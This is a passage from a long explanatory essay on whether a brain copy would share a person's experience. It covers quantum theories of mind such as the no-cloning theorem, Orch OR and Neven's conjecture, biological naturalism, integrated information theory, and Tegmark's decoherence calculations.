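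Storing an experience therefore means turning quantum information into classical information, and much of it gets lost on the way. Holevo's theorem says that nobody can extract more than one classical bit from each qubit. Remembering means using the stored bits to prepare a quantum state that resembles the original. D'Ariano and Faggin give the best average fidelity for this as

*F* = (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *d*)

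where *d* is the number of distinguishable states of the buffer and *M* is the number of specimens of the experienced state that the memory process can measure. For one specimen of one qubit, this is 2/3, the figure for measuring a qubit and preparing a new one to match. A buffer of 12 qubits has 4,096 distinguishable states, so with a single specimen the fidelity would be about 0.0005. Reaching 0.9 would take around 37,000 specimens.

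They suggest that the brain supplies these specimens by preparing the same state repeatedly while a person pays attention. The no-cloning theorem allows this only if the brain can rerun the process that produced the state, much as a laser with the right settings can produce any number of identical photons. But then an outsider who knew the process could produce the state too. In their equations, each new experience results from the previous one, from classical input from the senses and memory, and from a random classical outcome, which they identify with free will. Anyone who knew the starting state, the rules, the inputs and the outcomes could calculate the woman's present experience and prepare it in a laboratory.

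D'Ariano and Faggin could reply that outsiders will never know all of this. That may be true, but then her privacy would depend on hidden facts about her history, as it could in a classical brain. *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024), which defends a related theory, argues instead that under the theorem a collection of identical mental states makes no sense. This goes too far, because physicists routinely make large collections of particles in identical states.

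In their theory, the woman's memories of childhood and of lying in the scanner are classical records, so the no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent the team from copying them. If the team could read those records, they could put them into a machine with its own quantum buffer. By D'Ariano and Faggin's principles, the machine would feel something when it remembered her childhood. The only thing the team could not copy would be the second or so of experience in her buffer during the scan, which she would soon have lost anyway.

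They also imagine teleporting a whole person, which would destroy the original, and say that whoever arrived would be the same individual, with the same thoughts and memories. But the team would need to teleport only the contents of the buffer.

### Georgiev and Dr Evil

In 2013, Georgiev connected the privacy of minds with the no-cloning theorem. He argued that if a mental state is a quantum state in the brain, even a very short-lived one, then nobody can fully observe or duplicate it, and a brain scanner would reveal only partial information about it. In *Inner privacy of conscious experiences and quantum information* (2020), he identified consciousness with the quantum information that nobody can observe, and the observable brain with the classical bits that measurements extract from that information.

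The usual objection is that quantum states in the brain vanish far too quickly to matter to thought. Georgiev replies that experiments set only an upper limit on the length of a conscious step. People can't tell which of two sensations came first if they are less than about 30 thousandths of a second apart, so he infers that a step lasts no longer than that. A computer's screen may refresh a hundred times a second while its processor takes billions of steps, and nobody could work out the processor's speed by watching the screen. Conscious steps might likewise last only trillionths of a second. The timing experiments therefore don't refute him, but this isn't evidence that such steps exist.

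Georgiev uses the no-cloning theorem to dismiss a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga. In Georgiev's retelling, Dr Evil is orbiting the Earth in an indestructible spaceship and preparing to destroy it. The Philosophy Defence Force, which never lies, writes to him that it has made 99 duplicates of him, each having exactly the same experiences and reading the same letter, and that it will torture the duplicates unless they surrender. Elga thinks that Dr Evil should take seriously the possibility that he is a duplicate, and surrender. Georgiev answers that the Force could not have made even one duplicate of a quantum mind, so Dr Evil has nothing to fear.

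This works against the puzzle as stated, but the Force does not need exact duplicates. Dr Evil can't tell one quantum state of his brain from another by introspection. A conscious copy with his memories and a slightly different quantum state would be just as sure that it was the real Dr Evil, so Dr Evil would have the same reason to worry.

Georgiev also thinks that the theorem prevents the self from being in two places at once. But if each conscious state lasts trillionths of a second, the woman goes through an enormous number of them every second. Something other than any one exact state must make them all hers, and he gives no reason to think that it is also impossible to copy.

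### Penrose and Hameroff: collapse in microtubules

In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose had already argued that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can calculate. Ordinary quantum mechanics could not explain such understanding, because a computer can in principle calculate its predictions. So he looked for new physics in the collapse of a superposition, when several possibilities give way to one. Penrose thinks gravity causes this collapse, which textbooks associate with measurement.

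A heavy object in a superposition of two places would curve space and time in two ways at once. Penrose considers this unstable, and estimates that the superposition would collapse by itself after a time of roughly

*t* ≈ ħ/*E*

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and *E* is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The more mass there is in two places, the sooner the collapse comes. He calls this objective reduction, because it happens whether or not anyone makes a measurement.

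Hameroff, the anaesthetist, proposed that this could happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that help give neurons and other cells their structure. In early versions of the theory, each tubulin molecule could be in a superposition of two shapes, while later versions rely on the molecules' electrical states (Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues, 2025, *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*). According to the theory, the superposition spreads through the microtubules until it reaches Penrose's threshold and collapses. Each collapse is a moment of experience, with an outcome that no computer could have calculated. The name "orchestrated objective reduction", or Orch OR, reflects the idea that the neuron's biology tunes the process.

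By Penrose's formula, a superposition that lasted a fortieth of a second would have a gravitational energy of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. That is about a trillionth of the energy of a typical molecular collision at body temperature, so a neuron would have to shield the superposition very well from such collisions.

If Orch OR is correct, the team could not copy a moment of experience while it was forming, because the microtubules would be in an unknown superposition. After the collapse, the tubulin molecules would be in definite states, and the theorem does not rule out copying those. So even a complete defence of Orch OR would not settle whether a copy made between two moments would carry on as the woman would have.

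### Neven and colleagues: experience when a superposition forms

In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), Neven, Zalcman, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and colleagues propose a change to Penrose's idea. They leave out gravity, whose effect on collapse nobody has observed in a laboratory, and suggest that a conscious moment occurs when a superposition forms.

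Their main reason for linking experience to the formation of a superposition, rather than its collapse, is a problem about signalling. Take three qubits in the entangled state |000⟩ + |111⟩, ignoring the overall scale, and send them to three distant cities. Measuring any one of them makes all three collapse. If collapse creates experience, which qubits have it? If only the one measured first does, the answer depends on the observer, because relativity allows observers moving at different speeds to disagree about which measurement came first. If all three do, someone in one city could send a coded message faster than light by instantly causing experiences in the others, as in Herbert's scheme with cloned photons. A superposition forms through local interactions, so placing the experience at that point avoids the problem.

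Neven and colleagues accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every branch of a superposition is equally real. They hold that a system in a superposition never experiences all of it at once. Suppose three qubits begin as 000 and evolve into a superposition of 100, 010 and 001. In each branch, the system experiences one of the three. If the qubits instead flip from 000 to 111, no superposition forms and the system experiences nothing.

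The no-cloning theorem rules out less copying of experience in Neven and colleagues' theory than in D'Ariano and Faggin's. The system experiences one of several distinguishable states, which people could in principle record and copy. The structure of the superposition also shapes how the experience feels, and an unknown superposition can't be copied. But Neven and colleagues hope to produce particular feelings by preparing chosen quantum states, and a known preparation could be repeated to produce the same feeling again.

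Their proposed test would link a living brain to a quantum computer, entangling qubits in the machine with quantum systems in the brain. If the brain's system has *N* distinguishable states and the computer's has *M*, the combined system has *N* × *M* states. They predict that the person would report richer experiences than before. No existing technology could make such a link, and nobody knows which systems in the brain, if any, could take part.

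This test is attractive because the person can say what changes. But reports of richer experience would not be enough to confirm the conjecture, since a cochlear implant also enriches experience and its signals are classical. The experimenters would have to compare the entangled link with a classical one that affected the neurons in the same way. If the person's reports differed between the two, the classical signals could not fully account for them.

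### Ordinary chips and quantum computers

All these theories imply that the silicon machine from Tuesday morning would not have the woman's experience. Its bits are classical, and its program never puts them into the quantum states that the theories require. Neven and colleagues write that ordinary computers "have become intelligent but may never become conscious". The electrons in a chip do have quantum states, so a panpsychist might say that they have tiny experiences, but these would be unrelated to the breakfast conversation.

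The theories differ about what the machine could do. Penrose expects it to understand less than she does, because no program can calculate what happens in her microtubules. D'Ariano and Faggin say that a computer with a few gigabytes of memory could simulate a dozen qubits. If that is the size of the conscious buffer, a laptop could calculate the odds of each of her choices and pick one at random according to those odds. The machine could then feel nothing and still talk exactly as she might have. Anyone who accepts this has to answer Chalmers's objection that a rational, attentive being would then be completely wrong about its own experience.

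A quantum computer, however, could be conscious, at least on the principles D'Ariano and Faggin set out, because its qubits can be in a pure, entangled state, which is all their theory requires of a conscious system. Yet according to Closer To Truth's *Faggin's Quantum Information-Based Panpsychism*, Faggin himself argues that no machine can have or create quantum consciousness because it is not reproducible. This doesn't follow from the no-cloning theorem, which rules out copying an unknown state but not creating a new one. Faggin also believes that conscious agents existed before space and time and temporarily inhabit bodies. This might explain why he excludes machines, but the principles don't require it.

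*I, Quantum Robot* (2008) concludes, more modestly, that a robot controlled by a quantum computer could not clone itself and would be an individual in a way that ordinary robots are not. This holds only if nobody knows how the robot's state came about, because its makers could otherwise run the same program on a second robot.

A mind made only of quantum states would also be very unlike a human one. According to the global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised regions, and broadcasting involves copying. In *What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer*, the artist and physicist Libby Heaney (2026) works out what would replace broadcasting in an isolated quantum system, though she doesn't claim that such machines are conscious. She finds that entanglement could spread information across the whole system without it being present in any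 single part. For example, the states |000⟩ + |111⟩ and |000⟩ − |111⟩ look the same to anyone who examines one qubit at a time, and differ only when someone measures all three together. The system would also have no lasting record that it could turn into a story about its past. For that, it would need something like the classical memory that D'Ariano and Faggin attribute to human beings.

In 2021, Neven and his co-authors sketched a quantum machine with feelings. One part would prepare a quantum state that they argue might be pleasant, and another would use error correction to protect it from disturbance. The machine would also translate measurements of its own condition into English words for feelings, so it could report being content or distressed. These reports would be poor evidence of feeling, because the designers would have chosen which words went with which measurements.

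Orch OR sets a harder condition: to be conscious, a machine would need enough mass in superposition, kept sufficiently isolated, to collapse in the way Penrose describes. The qubits in a quantum computer hardly shift any mass, so by Penrose's formula gravity would take far too long to collapse them, and an ordinary measurement would end the calculation first. A classical computer could also work out the quantum computer's operations, given enough time. Penrose's formula doesn't require the mass in superposition to be part of a living cell.

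## The view that consciousness needs living tissue or a particular physical structure

The quantum theories rule out the woman's experience in an ordinary chip because its bits are classical. Other writers reach much the same conclusion without quantum physics. They accept that a team could copy the organisation of her brain, and perhaps that the copy would talk and act as she does, but they deny that it would therefore feel anything. The no-cloning theorem does not affect their argument, because they object to the kind of system the team has built, however accurately it copies her brain.

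Several arguments that seem to be about silicon are really about conventional computers, which are only one way to use it. A conventional computer stores a simulated neuron as numbers in memory. Engineers also make neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of the brain's design and could, at the extreme, give every neuron the separate physical unit that Shiller's argument seems to call for. The arguments about conventional computers may not apply to such a machine.

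### Searle and the simulated storm

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the shapes it prescribes, which are excellent answers to the questions. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

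Searle's water-pipe example against functionalism is a variation on this story that is closer to the case of the copied woman. In it, the program reproduces the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the man carries it out by opening and closing valves in a huge system of pipes. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026) stress in *From Maps to Metabolism* that Searle regarded brains as thinking machines and accepted that other machines could think if they had causal powers equivalent to the brain's. In his view, a program could have the right structure and still lack these powers, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

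The usual reply to the Chinese room is that the man is only part of a system, and he doesn't need to understand Chinese, just as a single neuron doesn't. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say there would then be two minds in one head, and the man could speak for only one of them. The thought experiment alone can't settle whether they are right.

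A better reply to the comparison with rain comes from a commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, who points out that a simulated calculator really adds and an emulated Atari console really lets you play its games. The rainstorm example helps only if we already know whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition. Seth, who also uses the example, accepts that if computation were sufficient for consciousness, a simulation would be sure to produce it.

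Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, develop this reply most carefully. They agree that a climate model only represents a storm, because people have to interpret its numbers as pressure and wind. But they argue that calling a machine a simulation does not change what happens inside it. If consciousness depends on a pattern of causes and effects, and the machine physically has that pattern, then it has what consciousness requires. They do not claim that every simulation would be conscious, or that any existing one is. In their view, anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to say what it lacks, a question Searle left to neuroscience.

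### Does a computer compute if nobody interprets it?

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks he can answer the question without waiting for neuroscience. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that physical systems do not compute by themselves. Voltages vary smoothly, and in his view they become 0s and 1s only when somebody decides which ranges of voltage to treat as the same symbol and what the symbols mean. Lerchner calls this person the mapmaker.

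He gives the example of a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. With one key, the series represents a melody, and with another, a stream of stock prices. Nothing in the physics makes either reading the correct one, so he concludes that the device does not intrinsically compute anything. He argues that mapmakers need experiences before they can form concepts and assign symbols to them, so consciousness has to come before computation and computation can't produce it. He uses the term "abstraction fallacy" for treating a description as if it were the thing described.

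The example shows that a machine's physics does not determine what its symbols are about, but functionalists don't need the physics to do that. Chalmers's list of components, states and rules does not include the states' names or what they refer to. Relabelling notes as prices does not change which state leads to which.

A recording of one run is also not a computation. Kanai and Ma require that the machine's states affect how it would respond to other inputs and to interference. Suppose an engineer flips the bit in the woman's copy that records whether a certain neuron has fired. If the later states change as the rules of her brain's organisation predict, the copy has that organisation whether or not anyone observes it. If someone had instead invented a code after the event to match the states of a bucket of water to those of her brain, disturbing the water would not have the predicted effects.

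Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical facts still don't determine where the system ends or how finely to divide its states. In Lerchner's example, the difference between 2.0 and 2.1 volts has physical effects, and someone has to decide to ignore them. This is their side's best point, but it applies to brains too. No two spikes from a neuron have exactly the same shape, and neuroscientists ignore most of the differences.

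Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, whatever the symbols mean, and never because something hurts. A sodium channel in a neuron likewise opens because of the voltage across the membrane. He would answer that in a living brain the pain is the physical process, so it has physical effects. But a functionalist can say the same of the physical process in the chip. Lerchner says that if the chip were conscious, this would be due to its material, whatever program it ran. Yet different programs make currents flow through the same chip in different places at different times, so the physical processes differ too. To rule out experience in all of them, he would need an account of which physical processes involve experience, and he claims not to need one.

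His conclusion applies to software on any hardware, including analogue neuromorphic chips if people read their states as symbols. He allows that an artificial system with the right physical dynamics could be conscious, so the conclusion does not extend to silicon as such.

### Seth's case from the living body

Biological naturalism, as Seth uses the term, is the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He has a positive argument for it, which starts from how brains perceive:

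1. The brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they turn out wrong. What a person sees is the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals.
2. The brain makes the same kind of guesses about the inside of the body, such as the heartbeat and blood pressure. Their main purpose is control. Blood pressure has to rise briefly when someone stands up, for example, or they may faint.
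3. Emotions and moods are how these guesses about the body feel from the inside. That explains why they feel good or bad, whereas the sight of a table mostly just tells you where the table is.
4. The need to stay alive doesn't stop at the level of the brain. Each cell, including each neuron, keeps rebuilding its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
5. So there is no clean boundary between the predictions that make up experience and the living material that makes them, and consciousness probably depends on life.

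Biologists call the self-building in step 4 autopoiesis. A cell produces itself, unlike a car factory, which produces cars.

Seth uses the free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, to connect the cell's chemistry with the brain's predictions. Free energy here is a quantity that a system could in principle calculate from its own sensory signals. It sets an upper limit on how surprising those signals are, given what the system expects. Under simple assumptions, a system that reduces its free energy reduces its prediction errors. Seth suggests that this process and the thermodynamic process that keeps a cell alive may be physically the same, though he says researchers still argue about what the equivalence means.

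The woman's copy may need to predict a heartbeat, because her brain predicted hers. But the copy's heart would be simulated too, and nothing would decay if the predictions were wrong. Seth cites Aru and colleagues' phrase that living systems have "skin in the game".

Seth distinguishes two conclusions. The first is that people can understand human consciousness only by taking into account that humans are living organisms. The second is that nothing without life could be conscious. Steps 1 to 3 of his argument are a good case for the first but a weaker one for the second. They explain why experience is organised around a body that has to be kept alive, but a machine could have inherited that organisation from a living brain.

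Step 4 has to support the stronger conclusion, which is difficult because self-maintenance continues when consciousness stops. Neurons go on repairing themselves under a general anaesthetic and in dreamless sleep. Seth agrees that life can exist without consciousness, and says he has not explained what distinguishes conscious living systems from the others. The obvious candidates, such as how the brain combines signals, are matters of organisation, which the team could copy. Seth also observes that every system known to be conscious is alive. But all of them also evolved on Earth, and few people would conclude that consciousness requires evolution on Earth.

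Seth discusses a more specific proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane. Lane suggests that the feelings of complex animals depend on strong electrical fields produced by their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting this process. The proposal is testable, because an anaesthetic that abolished consciousness without affecting the mitochondrial fields would be evidence against it.

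Kleiner objects that most of these features may not be unique to life. Seth himself gives this some support by allowing that a robot with a limited supply of energy and a body to protect could regulate itself in a real, non-biological way. Unlike cells, it would not rebuild its own material. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* argues that anyone who accepts the free energy principle should think it *more* likely that language models are conscious. The argument has some merit, since engineers train such models by reducing their errors in predicting text.

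### When silicon can't be separated from its function

Conventional computers are built so that the same program gives the same result on any machine. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this immortal computation, because the program can outlive any particular hardware. He contrasts it with mortal computation, which can't be separated from the hardware it runs on. Immortal computation takes energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, and Seth argues that brains use too little energy to be computing this way.

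Silicon can also behave this way. In the 1990s, the engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.

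Copying such a circuit would be much harder than copying a file, even though it is made entirely of silicon and does not depend on an unknown quantum state. If the woman's brain works like this, the team has an engineering problem unrelated to the no-cloning theorem. They could still simulate the physics that makes the circuit work, including the temperature. Seth replies that the simulation would carry out different computations from the original, and that nobody knows whether this matters for consciousness.

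In 2025, Jaan Aru and Borjan Milinkovic defended a related view they call biological computationalism. They accept that the brain computes, but say its computation mixes discrete events such as spikes with continuous processes such as electric fields, has no clean separation between large and small scales, and is shaped by the brain's limited energy supply. On this view, a conscious machine need not be alive, but it would have to compute through its own physical processes as a brain does. *Computation & Consciousness*, a reply to Godfrey-Smith and Seth, argues that people who deny that consciousness is computation use the word "computation" ambiguously. If the word covers continuous processes too, much of the disagreement is about which computations matter and what can carry them out.

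### Block's question about meat

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, Block, who had earlier used the population of China in a thought experiment against functionalism, distinguishes a role from its realiser, the physical mechanism that fills it. Fragility is the role of breaking when hit, and its realiser is whatever makes the object break, which is different in a wine glass and a dry biscuit. Computational functionalists say that the right role is enough for consciousness. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block thinks they neglect the possibility that consciousness needs the biological mechanisms below the level of computation.

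He points out that the choice affects which creatures we should think are conscious. If roles matter most, an AI system that reasons and reports on its own states is a better candidate than an insect. But the insect is the better candidate if the biological realisers matter most, because its neurons work much like ours. So people can't simply add up the evidence for both.

Block admits that someone could describe the mechanisms themselves as computations at a lower level. He answers that anyone who keeps going down will eventually reach something that is not computation. This is probably right, but it does not show that consciousness depends on anything at that level. Lerchner gives the example of an artificial heart, which pumps blood but does not release the hormones a real heart does, and patients can suffer as a result. This could mean that the material matters, or equally that the engineers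 copied too few of the heart's roles and should make a device that releases the hormones too.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues, specifies what a simulation would lack. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that IIT makes consciousness depend on something neither computational nor distinctively biological. According to IIT, a system is conscious if its parts affect one another in a way that no division of the system into separate parts would preserve. The quantity Φ (phi) measures how much would be lost under the least damaging division. A set of parts has an experience of its own only if its Φ is higher than that of any overlapping set.

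A circuit with two units, A and B, illustrates the idea. Each is on or off, and at every tick each takes the state the other had one tick earlier. If A is on and B is off, then at the next tick A will certainly be off and B on. If the wire from B to A is cut and A receives random noise instead, A is equally likely to be on or off at the next tick, so the cut destroys one bit of information. Cutting the wire from A to B also destroys one bit. Every way of dividing the circuit destroys some information, so Φ is above zero.

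Suppose instead that A drives B and no wire runs from B to A. Then removing B's influence on A changes nothing, so Φ is zero. For the same reason, according to IIT, a network in which signals only run forward is not conscious.

A conventional computer can simulate the first circuit. Two memory cells hold the states of A and B, and the program reads both, swaps them and writes them back, so the simulation matches the circuit at every tick. But no wire connects the two cells. They affect each other only through the processor, over several steps of its clock, and the processor's wiring is the same whatever program it runs. IIT measures this wiring and the influences that run through it. The program describes a loop between A and B, but the computer has no such loop between two physical units.

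Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, analysed a case like this, in which a basic computer made of simple on-off units stores its program in memory and perfectly simulates another system of such units. According to IIT, the two do not have the same experience, whatever the simulated system does. They conclude that a digital computer might be able to simulate a person's behaviour, possibly by simulating the neurons in the person's brain, without having the person's experience. Ordinary chips contain small loops, for example in their memory cells, so under IIT they could have many tiny experiences, but none of these would be the woman's.

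None of this counts against silicon itself, since Seth notes that, on IIT, a network with the right physical feedback loops is conscious to some degree whatever it is made of. If the team gave each neuron its own circuit and connected the circuits as her neurons are connected, the machine could have a structure of causes and effects much like hers. Not every neuromorphic chip would have this structure. Some save space by using one digital circuit to simulate many neurons in turn, and on IIT these should be little better candidates for consciousness than an ordinary processor.

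### Objections to integrated information theory

In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. One objection to the theory is that it counts the wrong things as conscious. In 2014 Aaronson argued on his blog that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, which does nothing anyone would call intelligent, would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In a reply subtitled "the conscious grid", he invited Aaronson to stare at a blank wall, and argued that the experience of empty space depends on grid-like parts of the brain. This surprising prediction does not by itself refute IIT, but it is hard to test because the grid could not report an experience.

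Another objection is that Φ can differ between machines that seem to have no important differences. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes pairs of machines of the same size that go through corresponding states and do the same things, although one has feedback and the other does not. They differ only in which pattern of 0s and 1s stands for which state, yet the machine with feedback has a Φ above zero and the other has a Φ of zero. IIT's supporters can answer that the machines are wired differently and that their theory is about wiring. Critics ask why that difference should matter to experience.

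IIT also faces a problem about self-knowledge, as *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out. When the copy says on Tuesday that it is enjoying the smell of coffee, IIT implies that it is wrong, although the same pattern of events leads the woman to say the same thing and be right. Chalmers's fading argument raises this difficulty for anyone who separates experience from function, and IIT's precision does not remove it.

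Finally, nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. There are 2^(*n*−1) − 1 ways to divide *n* units into two groups, which is 524,287 for 20 units and about 10⁹⁰ for 300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theory also requires the calculation for every candidate set of units. Researchers can estimate simpler quantities that they hope behave like Φ, but if a prediction then fails, the estimate might be wrong rather than the theory.

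### What could tell the views apart

Asking the copy whether it is conscious would not help settle the question. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the machine is conscious, and it then says, "Of course I'm conscious." The statement should raise the estimate only if a conscious copy would be more likely to say it than an unconscious one. But the team built the machine to say what the woman would say. Functionalists, Searle and IIT's supporters all expect it to claim consciousness if it works, so the estimate should stay at 30 per cent.

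We would learn more from silence or confusion, which would suggest that the team had left something out. A report would also be stronger evidence if it came from a machine that had never had access to human descriptions of experience. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed such a test for AI systems, in which testers keep the system from learning about consciousness and see whether it comes up with the idea. The woman's copy could not take the test, because it remembers a lifetime of conversations about feelings.

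*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) grants that first-person reports can be strong evidence, but argues that they can't settle which entity is supposed to be conscious. If the copy runs on twenty servers that also handle a bank's payroll, its report might come from the program, the servers or some part of them. IIT, unlike most of the other views, has a rule for deciding which entity is conscious.

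Experiments on living people are more promising, though they face a similar limit. According to IIT, silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could have fired. If a surgeon temporarily disabled some silent neurons, the person's experience should therefore change even if the activity of the rest of her brain stayed the same. But she would report no difference, because her mouth would move just as it would have otherwise. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) generalises this into a dilemma. Researchers test a theory by comparing the experience it predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience they infer from reports or behaviour. If the internal workings can vary while the reports stay the same, someone can always find a case in which the theory's prediction and the report disagree. If the two always vary together, no experiment could prove the theory wrong.

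In practice, researchers assume that healthy people's reports are mostly accurate and ask which theory fits them best. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published recordings of brain activity from 256 people looking at images. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the recordings did not show this. Some predictions of the global workspace theory also failed. Such results can weaken a theory of human consciousness, but they can't show directly whether it applies to chips.

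Brain implants might come closer to testing these views. Some people with damage to the visual cortex have blindsight: they can point to objects or guess their shapes while insisting that they see nothing. Suppose surgeons replaced part of such a patient's damaged cortex with software on a conventional chip, and her performance became normal. If she then said that she could see, that would be some evidence that digital parts can support experience, although most of her brain would still be alive. If she performed perfectly but still denied seeing anything, and a neuromorphic implant with the brain's own pattern of connections restored her sight, that would strongly support IIT. If only living tissue restored it, that would strongly support Seth's and Block's views.

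Even this experiment would work only if the implants led to different reports. If two devices affected the rest of the brain in exactly the same way, comparing them would be as uninformative as flipping Chalmers's switch. The same applies to the woman's copy. If the team ran it on a conventional computer on Tuesday and on a perfect neuromorphic equivalent on Wednesday, it would ask for coffee in the same words both days, but IIT would imply that only Wednesday's machine could taste it.

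## Does the brain preserve quantum states long enough to matter?

An unknown quantum state might not last in warm, wet tissue. This doubt applies both to theories that treat experience as a quantum state and to the idea that a brain holds details nobody can copy.

How long a quantum state would have to last in the brain depends on what it does there. A neuron's spike takes about a millisecond, while speech and thought take between a hundredth of a second and a second. A state that the scanner missed on Monday and that influenced the woman at breakfast on Tuesday would have to survive overnight. A freebit arriving from space on Tuesday would need no lasting coherence, but it would not have been in her brain for the scanner to miss on Monday.

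### A million sodium ions

The physicist Max Tegmark made the best-known calculation in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999). He supposed that a neuron was in a superposition of firing and resting, and worked out how quickly its surroundings would destroy the superposition.

The inside of a resting neuron is about 0.07 volts negative compared with the outside. When the neuron fires, channels in its membrane open and sodium ions rush in until the inside is about 0.03 volts positive. Tegmark calculated that about a million ions cross, based on this change in voltage, the thickness of the membrane and the area of bare membrane on a typical nerve fibre. A neuron that was both firing and resting would therefore have about a million ions both inside and outside the membrane, in positions roughly ten nanometres apart.

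Anything that bumps into one of these ions reveals which side it is on. At body temperature the quantum wavelength of a water molecule is about 0.03 nanometres, hundreds of times smaller than the distance between the two positions, so a single collision is enough. If each ion collides Λ times a second and there are *N* ions, the superposition lasts about

τ ≈ 1/(*N*Λ)

A lone ion would keep its quantum state for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds before colliding with a water molecule. With a million ions, the first collision comes a million times sooner, after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, which is less time than light takes to cross an atom. Collisions with other ions would disrupt the state about as quickly, and the electric pull of nearby ions would do so in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

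Tegmark uses the example of a speck floating in a jar of water to explain how a single molecule can cause decoherence. A water molecule that hits the speck barely slows it, because it carries away only a tiny share of the speck's momentum, but it also carries away nearly all the information about where the speck was. Friction therefore takes far longer than decoherence. Tegmark suspects that people who expected long-lived quantum effects in the brain had overlooked this difference.

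These figures make the team's job easier. Whenever a neuron fires, the surrounding water and ions pick up a record of it, just as sunlight picks up a record of the book on the table. The no-cloning theorem therefore doesn't stop anyone from recording whether the neuron fired.

Tegmark also argued that consciousness could not be quantum even if some undiscovered part of the brain kept its quantum state for a long time, because the neurons would decohere that part as soon as it influenced them. This is a good argument against a long-lasting quantum state in constant contact with neurons. It is weaker against one that stays isolated and acts only occasionally, because a scan made while it was isolated would still miss it.

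The physicist Henry Stapp, whose theory Tegmark had discussed, replied in a paper with the same title as Tegmark's, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). He says that his theory presumes strong decoherence, and that the effects by which thoughts influence the brain survive it and are not the ones used in quantum computing. Tegmark's calculation may not rule out a theory of this kind, but the theory gives no reason to expect a long-lived superposition that a scanner would miss.

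### How long a microtubule could hold out

Supporters of Orch OR, the theory of Penrose and Hameroff, have always placed the important superpositions in microtubules rather than in firing neurons. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agree with Tegmark that a neuron is unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and resting, but they dispute his separate calculation for microtubules.

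For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a disturbance that travels along the tube and carries the charge of about 940 electrons. He supposed it was in a superposition of two places at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of the tube. The electric field of the nearest ion would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. He left out collisions with water because some physicists think the water around microtubules is ordered and belongs to the quantum system.

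Hagan and colleagues answer that Orch OR contains no such kink. In the theory, each tubulin molecule is in a superposition of two shapes, and the atomic nuclei in the two shapes are only about a nucleus's width apart, roughly ten million times less than Tegmark assumed. They also treat tubulin as an electric dipole, with separated positive and negative charges, and account for how water weakens electric forces. These changes lengthen the time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, with nearly all of the gain coming from the smaller displacement.

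They then suggest how a microtubule might preserve a quantum state for longer. A gel of the protein actin forms and dissolves inside neurons. It could wrap bundles of microtubules in ordered water while they compute, then turn liquid again to let the result out. They estimate that this would preserve the state for between a hundredth and a tenth of a second. Energy from the cell might also sustain the quantum state, as a power supply does in a laser at room temperature. But the cell would have to supply that energy in just the right way, and the gel estimate depends on nothing within hundreds of nanometres disturbing the bundle.

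Hagan and colleagues also object that Tegmark's formula gives shorter decoherence times at lower temperatures, although experience shows that cold protects quantum states. *Quantum Models of Mind* replies that this criticism misjudges the temperatures at which the formula applies. Either way, the woman's brain is at 37 °C, where Tegmark meant his estimate to hold.

A newer estimate of about 10⁻⁶ seconds falls between these figures. Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, reach it by treating the inside of a microtubule as a cavity whose ordered water interacts strongly with the tubulin walls. They propose to check this by looking for a characteristic splitting in the frequencies that a microtubule absorbs. They don't adopt Penrose and Hameroff's account of consciousness, and they point out that much shorter times can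 be useful. In some marine algae, light-absorbing molecules stay in a superposition for about 4 × 10⁻¹³ seconds, which they think helps to move energy efficiently. People can grow new algae without copying any quantum state, so a quantum effect can be useful to a living thing without preventing us from copying what matters about it.

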